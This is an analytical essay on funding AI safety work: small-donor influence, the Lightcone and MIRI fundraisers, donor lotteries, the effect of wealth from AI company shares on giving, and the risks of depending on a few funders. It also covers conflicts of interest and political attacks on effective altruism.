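Political gifts have some drawbacks that charitable gifts do not. They are not tax-deductible, campaigns must disclose the names of people who give more than $200, and only US citizens and permanent residents may donate. Well-known donors may also attract enemies, and Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he worried about retaliation for his national political work. That risk is much lower for someone who gives $200, although anyone who hopes to work in government may prefer to avoid a public record of partisan donations.

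The effect of such a gift on AI safety is much harder to judge. The candidate may lose, change position after winning, or have no influence over AI laws. The cap makes a small donation more likely to add something a large donor could not, but it doesn't make a good result more likely.

### What recent fundraisers kept going

Two campaigns over the winter of 2025–2026 show what individual donors can do for organisations that struggle to raise money from foundations. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. It had less than a month's spending in the bank and expected to close if it could not raise $1.4 million.

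The second was MIRI's first public fundraiser since 2019. MIRI (2025) says it had largely given up technical research and now tried to warn the public and policymakers about the race to build superintelligent AI, so its donors were paying mainly for advocacy. It had about $10 million in reserve, enough for around 15 months at the roughly $8 million it expected to spend in 2026.

| | Lightcone Infrastructure | MIRI |
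|---|---|---|
| Target | $2M to carry on as before; $3M hoped for | $6M |
| Raised from donors | $1.46M on one donation site | $1.8M |
| Number of donors | 69 on that site | About 350 |
| Average gift | About $21,000 | About $5,100 |
| Match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 12.5%, up to $325,000 | One-to-one, up to $1.6M |
| Expected position without the money | Closure | About 15 months of reserves |

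The Lightcone figures come from *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org, and may leave out gifts made elsewhere. With an average of $21,000, large gifts must have supplied much of the money. Lightcone lists the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb among the people who have donated or strongly recommended donating.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls all 350 donors small, but about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 averaged $1,000 each, they gave $300,000, a sixth of the total, and the top 50 averaged about $30,000 each. Just over half of the donors were new, and they provided 38% of the money.

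MIRI raised more than two-thirds of its $1.8 million in the last week of December, including $582,000 on the final day. The match was probably one reason for the rush. MIRI's first count after the deadline was just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim all the matching money. How much donors added by claiming the match depends on what the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have done with any matching money left unclaimed.

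Lightcone is the better example of donors keeping an organization running. It believed that Coefficient Giving's staff still rated its work highly but could not recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. Lightcone has an obvious interest in saying so, though a Coefficient grantmaker did publicly describe LessWrong as strongly positive for AI safety. The previous winter, Lightcone had tried to raise $3 million, partly to cover two $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven, and had raised just over $2 million by the end of the campaign.

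In the appeal, Lightcone also proposed a system for coordinating grants among many funders. About seven months later, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which was expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, some of it from Moskovitz. If Lightcone had closed, someone else might have built a similar platform, but perhaps not in time for that round. Donations of about $1.5 million may therefore have influenced how a much larger sum was spent. This is the strongest argument for individual donors in recent AI safety funding, although people who gave tens of thousands of dollars probably deserve more of the credit than people who gave $100.

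Mikhail Samin, a critic of Lightcone, argued that LessWrong costs far less to run than Lightcone spends, and said he knew people who regretted their donations. In an earlier year, another commenter suggested halving staff salaries, which averaged about $230,000. A large foundation might have asked for changes before paying, but donors acting separately have little power to negotiate beyond deciding whether to give.

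### Do large funders follow small donors?

MIRI's campaign seems to have attracted one large gift. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to help it reach its $6 million target, which the public appeal had missed by about $2.6 million. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI does not say what prompted him, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the campaign did. Together, the two gifts were seven times what the 350 donors had given.

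A public fundraising campaign can show a large donor that an organisation has supporters who will pay for its work, and it sets a clear target that someone can complete. But a rich donor who already knew MIRI could have learned its budget by asking.

Public criticism has had less visible success. Many people objected to Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024, and Good Ventures partly reversed it more than a year later. Berger did not attribute the reversal to the objections, and he played down its importance because Open Philanthropy was already finding other donors for such work. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz said that whenever he explained a decision, people used the details to argue with him. He responded by being "less legible", so the criticism may have made the funder more secretive.

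The EA Forum and Manifund have tried to give ordinary supporters a more direct say in funding. In the forum's donation elections, which began in 2023, people pay into a common pot, which has been worth tens of thousands of dollars, and users vote on which charities share it. In 2024 Manifund ran EA Community Choice, a $200,000 programme for projects that support the movement. It gave each participant between $100 and $800 to distribute and used $100,000 to match their choices.

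The matching followed a method called quadratic funding, which rewards projects with many supporters. In its standard form, each project's share of the matching money depends on the square roots of the gifts it receives:

matching score = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)² – sum of the gifts

Suppose two projects each receive $1,000, one from 25 people who give $40 each and the other from 4 people who give $250 each. The first has a score of 24,000 and the second 3,000, so the first gets eight times as much matching money. Small donors have a lot of influence under this rule, but only because a sponsor has agreed in advance to let their donations determine how it divides the matching money.

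Programmes of this size can shift the field's priorities only if large funders treat the results as advice. Those funders have reasons to be cautious, because the voters choose to take part and many know the people whose projects they are judging. A popular vote also favours well-known projects, while the argument for small donors is that they can find lesser-known ones.

### Is the research worth a small donor's time?

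Large funders usually know more than small donors. Coefficient Giving has 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams, and they can read confidential plans and speak to an applicant's former colleagues. A project they have turned down may be an overlooked opportunity or may be weak.

Small donors can fund good projects that a foundation rejects for reputational reasons, but they need to distinguish these from projects it rejects because they are poor. Suppose a foundation rejects ten projects, two for reputational reasons and eight because they are poor. The first two would do twice as much good per dollar as the foundation's marginal grant, and the other eight a fifth as much. A donor who can identify the two good projects doubles the value of their money. One who picks from the ten at random does, on average, only 0.56 times as much good per dollar as the marginal grant ((2 × 2 + 8 × 0.2)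 ÷ 10), and would do better to copy the foundation. Before giving, a donor can ask the applicant which other funders have considered the project and why they said no.

Even good research may take more time than a small gift justifies. If someone spends 20 hours choosing where to send $1,000, and could have spent that time earning $50 an hour to donate, they give up a second $1,000 donation. The research would have to double the value of the first donation to make up for that.

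One answer to this problem is a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who chooses where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning matches their share of the pool. If 20 people put in $5,000 each, each has a 5% chance of directing the full $100,000, so on average each still directs $5,000.

The benefit comes from the time they save. Suppose 40 hours of research makes a donation 20% more valuable:

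| | Without a lottery | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| People who do the research | 20 | 1 |
| Total research time | 800 hours | 40 hours |
| Money they direct | 20 gifts of $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Total gain from research | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain per hour | $25 | $500 |

The lottery gives the group the same gain for a twentieth of the work. The winner also has good reason to spend more than 40 hours on the decision, and grantees are more likely to answer detailed questions from someone with $100,000 to give. The other entrants don't need to trust the winner's judgement any more than they would have without the lottery, because everyone would have given their own money away as they saw fit anyway.

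A lottery suits donors who have no special knowledge. If each of the 20 donors knew a different promising researcher who needed $5,000, giving directly would be better, because the draw would probably leave 19 of those researchers without support.

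## Does wealth from AI company shares make small donations less valuable?

Wealth from AI company shares will probably make small donations to AI safety less valuable once the new money arrives, but little has arrived so far. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. A small gift made now may therefore do more good than the same gift in two years, unless the field's ability to use money well grows as fast as its funding.

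### How much money is there?

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50 and the price had dropped to $87.64 by 23 November.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the pledge covers roughly 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the same pledge at nearly $80 billion, based on the last price private investors paid. The extra $32 billion came entirely from the higher share price.

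Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it still controls the shares. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the board could first do this when the shares reach $124.50. With the extra 2%, the fund's stake would be worth about $148 billion, about twice its value at listing.

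Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and about half of them take part. Within limits, the company adds three shares for every share pledged by an early employee and one for every share pledged by a later employee. If an early employee gives 1,000 shares, charity gets 4,000, worth about $350,000 at $87.64 each. If a later employee gives 1,000, charity gets 2,000, worth about $175,000.

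Anthropic makes the match in Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have no vote but are otherwise identical to ordinary shares, and they generally become ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Before the listing, Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the other shareholders bear the cost.

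TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the match would add $53 billion. On those figures, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one match. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the average pledge would be around $8 million at the later price, before any match. Former employees may account for some of the total, and a few early employees probably account for much of it, but these people are not small donors.

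The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, which would fit a company worth $500 billion. But OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to Ruwitch (2026), which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

The table values Anthropic's shares at $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | Current status | When it could pay for grants |
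|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $118B | Pledged, not legally binding | After restrictions of up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | In a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees and the match | $70B | Estimate of pledges and matching shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | Owned by the foundation | Already making grants |

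### From a pledge to a grant

This wealth helps an AI safety project only once somebody turns it into a grant. Anthropic's filing calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They also face the longest restrictions on selling their shares, up to 365 days from 18 November, although they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

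Other shareholders can sell in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $28 billion at $87.64 each. About 1.3 billion more shares can be sold between 15 December and 2 February as restrictions end, and another 1.7 billion soon after the company publishes its annual results. Many employees still have to wait until spring for most of their shares, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

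Money from donated shares may still take years to reach a charity. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors claim a tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. The law sets no deadline for those grants. Foundations can also be slow to give, and by late September the OpenAI Foundation had paid out less than 0.1% of the value of its stake.

AI safety may get only a small part of what these donors give. Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company because it also has commercial value. Anthropic suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company's other recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help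 them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about four times what small donors probably gave to all of AI safety in 2025, though it funds political work rather than research.

The founders' and employees' choices are even harder to predict. Many have ties to effective altruism, but the movement's donors give more to global health than to AI safety. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

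### The argument for giving sooner

In December 2025, effective altruists were already debating on the EA Forum whether to donate sooner, before wealth from Anthropic shares arrived. The argument for donating sooner is that donations have diminishing returns, so a dollar is most useful while money is scarce.

A common way to model this is to assume that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding. Each doubling then adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion a year helps as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. If F is total yearly funding and k is a constant:

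good done = k × ln(F)

value of one more dollar = k ÷ F

A dollar given when the field spends $1 billion a year is therefore worth three times as much as one given when it spends $3 billion. By the same rule, a dollar given in 2025, when AI safety received about $566 million, was worth 3.3 times as much as one given in 2026, if funders reach the expected $1.85 billion. Someone who starts giving now has already missed much of the advantage of giving early.

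How much value small donations retain depends mainly on how much of the new money goes to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. The next table applies the logarithmic rule to AI safety's expected 2026 funding plus different shares of that sum.

| Share going to AI safety | New money each year | Field's yearly total | Value of a later dollar, compared with 2026 |
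|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.37B | $2.2B | 0.83 |
| 5% | $1.85B | $3.7B | 0.50 |
| 20% | $7.4B | $9.25B | 0.20 |

At 1%, a small donor has little reason to hurry. At 5%, money saved for later would have to double to do as much good as a gift made in 2026, which takes about ten years at a 7% annual return. At 20%, it would have to grow fivefold.

Saving in AI company shares doesn't solve the problem. Other shareholders in the movement are likely to be rich too when those shares rise most, so the donor would have the most to give when AI safety least needed the money.

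Large funders can follow the same reasoning. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. In an announcement quoted by EA Funds, it called the increase a "one-off surge" and said it was giving more mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other funders to increase their giving in future. It wanted to fill gaps now and create projects that later donors could expand.

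If Coefficient does the same in AI safety, it will fund some of the opportunities that make early small gifts valuable. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. A funder that could shift money freely between years would do so until a dollar did as much good in one year as in the next. A small donor would then gain nothing by giving early. Coefficient cannot do this perfectly, because finding projects and hiring staff take time.

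GiveWell's response to the surge suggests that the logarithmic rule may exaggerate how quickly returns fall. If its other donors give about $490 million again, as in 2025, the extra money from Coefficient raises its total from about $665 million to $1.49 billion. Under the rule, the last dollar should then do 45% as much good as before, but GiveWell lowered its minimum standard for grants by only a quarter. The comparison is loose because GiveWell can spread the money over several years, and cuts in foreign aid had opened new funding gaps. AI safety also has fewer programmes that can absorb large sums by expanding their existing work.

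### Can the field learn to use more money?

The logarithmic model treats k as fixed, but it stands for everything that makes money useful, including trained researchers, competent organisations and knowledge of which approaches work. If these improve, a later dollar can be worth more than the basic model predicts. Suppose funding triples:

| Change in the field's capacity (k) | Value of a later dollar, compared with one now |
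|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 |
| Doubles | 0.67 |
| Triples | 1.00 |
| Quadruples | 1.33 |

Better information alone could make later donations much more effective. If researchers find that one approach to controlling advanced AI works and three others do not, donors can stop funding those three. Earlier donors would have had to split their money among all four or guess which would work.

Capacity may not improve so quickly, though. New researchers need training, and a new organisation can spend its first year hiring and finding an office. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically.

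Grantmakers disagree about what is holding the field back. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving thinks it is a shortage of grantmakers, and estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in about a year, while its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Hazell reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had been leaving good projects unfunded because it didn't have time to evaluate them.

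That is some of the best evidence against steeply falling returns in AI safety. Under the logarithmic rule with fixed capacity, the last dollar of $140 million should do only 29% as much good as the last dollar of $40 million. But the team was judging its own grants, most of them too recent to have clear results, and research projects are hard to compare.

Others doubt that more grantmakers would help much. The former lead of the Long-Term Future Fund thought that people who act on neglected ideas were scarcer than grantmakers, and EA Funds thinks the same of organisations and founders.

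How much a small donation adds depends on what limits the field. If the main limit is grantmakers' time, new wealth may sit in donor-advised funds while good projects wait, and a small donor who already knows of a good project can still help as much as before. If the field lacks good projects, wealthy donors will compete for the few there are, and a small gift will mostly replace their money. If founders are scarce, small sums matter most before an organisation exists, when they can help someone decide to leave a secure job.

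### Paying for capacity in advance

Some people would spend money now to prepare the field for later donations. In EA Forum discussions in spring 2026 about preparing for the listing, people called for more grantmakers, independent advisers for new donors, and founders willing to start organisations. One worry was that employees who didn't find good advice in time would put their shares into donor-advised funds and leave them there.

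A first grant can be worth many times its cost if it creates an organisation that later donors want to expand. Suppose one in ten grants of $25,000 leads to an organisation that can use $1 million a year, so each success costs $250,000. If the organisation does 20% more good with its $1 million than the donors' next-best option would, the gain is worth $200,000 a year and exceeds the cost of the early grants during the second year. But if it does only 2% more good, the gain is worth $20,000 a year and takes more than 12 years to cover that cost.

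GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is making a similar bet. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive the money, so the charity has raised investment to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each. If the expected donations arrive, a shortage of phones should not delay the payments.

The risk is that an organisation prepares for money that never comes. Before the listing, one commenter on the EA Forum recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund was spending freely. When FTX collapsed, more people were competing for about as much money as before. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded and its wealth is far easier to verify, but an organisation that hires staff in early 2027 because a founder has pledged money is still relying on a promise the founder can withdraw.

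Small donors can support this kind of preparation through the Transformative AI Fund, or by paying for a pilot project run by someone they know. BlueDot Impact and other intermediaries for large funders now make the same kind of grant, so a small donor's money may again replace money from a large funder. A reasonable test is whether the project would have to wait, shrink or stop without the small donor's money.

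### Saving in case the money does not arrive

Saving a donation for later looks like a poor choice if funding is sure to grow, but a better one if the new wealth might collapse. Suppose the field receives $2 billion a year now and will receive either $6 billion or $1 billion in two years. By the logarithmic rule, a dollar saved until then would be worth a third as much as a dollar given today if funding rose, and twice as much if it fell. If both outcomes are equally likely, the saved dollar is worth 1.17 times as much on average, before any interest. Waiting is therefore better in this example, even though funding is expected to rise to $3.5 billion on average.

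In this example, saving is better if the chance of a collapse is above 40%. A fall to half of current funding would be severe, but the field lost much of its expected money in 2022, when FTX failed and Facebook's share price slumped. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, although a spokesperson said he and Tuna had moved that stake into a nonprofit. A crash in AI shares could therefore hurt several of the field's funders at once.

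A small donor who saves for this reason should keep the money in investments that do not depend on AI companies, and should be confident that they will eventually give it away. The saved dollar is worth 1.17 on average if they are certain to donate it, but only 0.93 if there is a one-in-five chance that they spend it on something else.

A reserve is also worth less to someone who expects the next two years to determine whether powerful AI is safe. A donor who can't decide can give some of the money now and save the rest, so that neither a boom nor a crash makes the whole decision a mistake.

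### Moving to causes the new donors neglect

A donor can also give to a cause that will attract less of the new money. Suppose someone thinks a dollar for AI safety does twice as much good as a dollar for preventing nuclear war. If AI safety funding triples while nuclear funding stays the same, then under the logarithmic rule a dollar for AI safety will do only two-thirds as much good as a dollar for preventing nuclear war. The donor would do more good by switching, even if they still think AI is the greater danger.

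Within AI safety, the new donors may favour technical research, which many of them understand from their own jobs. Campaigns to slow or stop AI development could gain much less, since people who own AI shares have a financial interest in the companies' success. Anthropic has promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Lobbying groups in the United States also generally cannot offer donors a tax deduction, which matters much more to someone giving away shares that have risen a hundredfold than to someone giving $200 from their salary.

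However, donors can't easily predict what others will neglect. Animal welfare gets a small part of the movement's money, but some observers expect it to be among the causes that gain the most. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes the same wealth will transform work on extreme poverty. A small donor who leaves AI safety to avoid the new money could find that it has reached their next cause too.

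## What are the dangers of depending on a few funders?

An AI safety group that depends on one or two funders can lose most of its income at once, drift towards its funders' opinions, go easy on companies whose shares fund its grants, or become a political target. The evidence is strongest for the sudden loss of income and weakest for the drift in opinions. Small donors can help a modest organisation survive the loss of a grant, but they do much less to reduce the other three dangers.

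### Sudden loss of income

FTX's collapse showed how quickly a funder can disappear, and some grantees now rely on Coefficient Giving for nearly all their donations. Epoch AI, for example, lists every gift of $70,000 or more it has received since 2022. The stated amounts add up to $50.1 million, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Coefficient's share dropped to 86% in 2025 but rose to 98% in 2026.

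Epoch's other regular funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offers only partial protection, because Dustin Moskovitz supplied 46% of its main 2026 round. The list leaves out smaller gifts and Epoch's contracts with companies and governments, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is below 96%.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives no breakdown by funder, but Coefficient's three-year grant could account for almost all of the total. The only figure for 80,000 Hours is a rough one from Longterm Wiki's machine-written page *80,000 Hours*.

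| Grantee | Coefficient Giving's share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 96% | Listed gifts of $70,000 or more, 2022–2026 |
| FAR.AI | Up to 96% | Commitments secured in 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | About 80% | Rough estimate of all funding |

Funders can also change their minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a grant to a researcher, then withdrew its support three days later over his public statements. He kept only an earlier quick grant.

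Coefficient is a much safer funder to depend on than FTX was. According to Pollard, it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and its largest AI grants run for several years, which gives grantees time to look for other money. Replacing it with five less reliable funders might not make grantees safer. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says he does not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive.

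Losing a funder is not always unfair either. When AI Safety Camp, a training programme, was in danger of closing, one commenter under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing it. If no project could ever lose its funding, the field would waste a lot of money.

Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but judging by the table, they have struggled to apply that lesson.

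### How much small donors would have to give

An organisation that loses its main funder may need about six months to replace it, since a large funder can take up to eight months to decide and the first application may fail.

Take an organisation that spends $200,000 a month and gets 80% of its income from one foundation and 20% from other large funders. When the foundation stops paying, the organisation has to find:

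small gifts needed = 6 × (monthly costs – monthly income from other funders) – reserves – savings from cuts

In the next table, the other funders keep paying $40,000 a month. The cuts reduce spending by a quarter, starting in the third month because staff need notice. The last column uses $690 per donor, the average gift to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025.

| Preparation | Small gifts needed over six months | Number of donors |
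|---|---|---|
| No reserves or cuts | $960,000 | About 1,390 |
| Reserves worth three months' spending | $360,000 | About 520 |
| The same reserves, plus cuts | $160,000 | About 230 |

With reserves and cuts, the organisation needs $320,000 a year in small gifts, about 13% of its original budget. That is a realistic target for a well-known group, since MIRI had about 350 donors in its last campaign, though some gave far more than $690.

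Donors can give the money before the emergency. If about 175 people gave $690 a year and the organisation saved it all, it would have an extra $360,000 after three years and could avoid the cuts. This works only if the main funder doesn't reduce its grant because the reserve is growing.

Small donors could not do the same for the largest grantees. Six months of Coefficient's current funding for Epoch is about $11.4 million, slightly more than small donors probably gave to all of AI safety in 2025.

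Small donors also could not help every organisation at once. If Coefficient stopped paying, its grantees would all appeal to the same donors. Twenty organisations like the one in the example would together need $3.2 million if they all had reserves and made cuts, and $19.2 million if none did. Small gifts can help protect an organisation that falls out of favour, but they offer little protection if the funder itself fails.

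### Do researchers choose questions that funders like?

Researchers who need grants have a reason to study what funders want to pay for. Some existential risk scholars have reported that senior colleagues urged them not to publish a critical paper, for fear of losing money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. The scholars did not know whether this fear was justified.

The best-known study of the community is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. They began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, which was spending heavily at the time. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field.

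The study argues that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research support each other. A student might join a campus group, read the same few books as other members, find a job through 80,000 Hours and then write for the forums that first attracted them. Members have now carried the community's ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations where they work.

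Money can also bring in people who do not share those ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024) that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take time off teaching, and treated the money like any other grant without asking about the beliefs behind it.

This is good evidence of how people enter the field and come to share assumptions, but it does not show that funders changed anyone's research. A foundation may pick people who already agree with it, and those people might have done the same work with another funder's money. The study also deliberately leaves out comparable communities, such as researchers in AI ethics, so it cannot show whether AI safety is unusually uniform. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that most of her interviewees were very earnest and that not all identified as effective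 altruists or longtermists.

Published safety research is narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% covered three topics. These were interpretability (studying the inner workings of models), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training. Only about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system.

Cost may explain much of funders' preference for technical research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also says that past grants mainly went to technical research, citing programmes at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as examples, so effective altruist foundations are not the only funders with this preference.

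People inside the field share some of the concern. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, lists insularity and too little independent thought among the mistakes they saw in the field. But the experts disagreed with one another more than outsiders might expect.

Independent checks would make conformity less harmful, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small, and one person classified all the papers.

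The main reply to concerns about concentrated funding is that funding is becoming more varied. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay that raises these concerns, concedes that governments and foundations outside the movement, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to pay for this work. Researchers may also misjudge what funders want. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy employee lukeprog reported a growing number of misconceptions about what the organization's catastrophic risk team would fund. A researcher who wrongly expects a refusal may still drop the question, so clearer explanations from funders would help.

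Funders could test for conformity by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and checking whether their research topics diverged over the next few years.

Small donors add little variety when they give through the usual funds. Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates projects for the much larger funders on Lightcone Commons. A donor who wants to fund research on an unpopular question has to find the researcher directly. A $690 gift could cover much of the cost of a cheap computational paper, but raising $200,000 for a study with human participants would take about 290 such gifts.

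### Who pays the groups that judge AI companies?

A group that tests AI models or proposes rules for AI companies has a conflict of interest if its donors' wealth depends on those companies. For example, a group with 10,000 donated Anthropic shares at $87.64 each, worth $876,400, would lose about $44,000 if its own critical report lowered the price by 5%. It can avoid that loss by selling the shares promptly, but it may still worry whether the donor will give again next year.

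Some grantees already have such ties. FAR.AI's supporters include the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's backers, alongside philanthropists.

Epoch has contracts with large AI companies and invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that these shares will rise if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. It seeks full editorial independence over publishable work and promises to disclose research sponsorship, but it still has a financial interest in the industry it measures. A crash in AI shares could also reduce its savings at the same time as its donors have less to give.

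Funders have tried three safeguards. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Manifund, the two funders donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way before the end of 2027.

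This prevents Coefficient from profiting directly, although "by default" allows for exceptions. But Coefficient is also one of the malaria charity's main supporters. If the shares rise, the charity may need less of Coefficient's money, which leaves Coefficient with more to spend elsewhere. Coefficient's staff might also find it harder to support a strict AI law that would cost the charity $50 million.

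In 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell who controls the shares or what the proceeds will fund. If the money goes to causes the couple already support, those causes will still gain when Anthropic does well.

The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and it says that none of its donors dominates. Manifund's description of this rule does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may also own shares in those companies. The rule also covers only Astralis's own income, so the groups it supports can still take AI company money from other sources. Even without this money, Astralis planned to give about $100 million in 2026.

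None of these rules covers friendship or marriage. Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years. A grantmaker can avoid decisions that affect a spouse's company, but avoiding decisions that affect friends and former colleagues is harder in a field where many people have lived or worked together.

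Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that other people should lead the opposition to them. The ties are real, but they do not prove that any particular test or policy paper was biased. To show that, someone would have to compare how groups with and without company money judge the same models.

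Small gifts from people with no link to the industry give an organisation some freedom to refuse money. If these gifts supply 5% of a $2.4 million budget, the organisation can turn down a questionable $120,000 gift and still pay its staff, but it could not refuse a grant that covers most of its salaries.

### Do a few donors buy influence over AI policy?

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Leading figures in AI had just called for slower development because of catastrophic risks, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that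 would weaken the United States against its competitors.

The criticism was part of a wider campaign. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports on an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

The slogans reflect a serious complaint that people on the left also make. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views of AI this leaves room for. A fellow can help a busy politician understand a new subject, but the funder decides which experts are available for free. Crozier (2026) makes a related charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent'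 groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that Anthropic's allies back supposedly independent groups warning about AI.

Funders do claim influence. In the same set of posts, lukeprog credits much of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked mostly behind the scenes for years. Examples include export controls on chips and the European Union's draft code of practice for AI models. Supporters can read this as evidence of patient expert work, but critics object that it happened out of public view.

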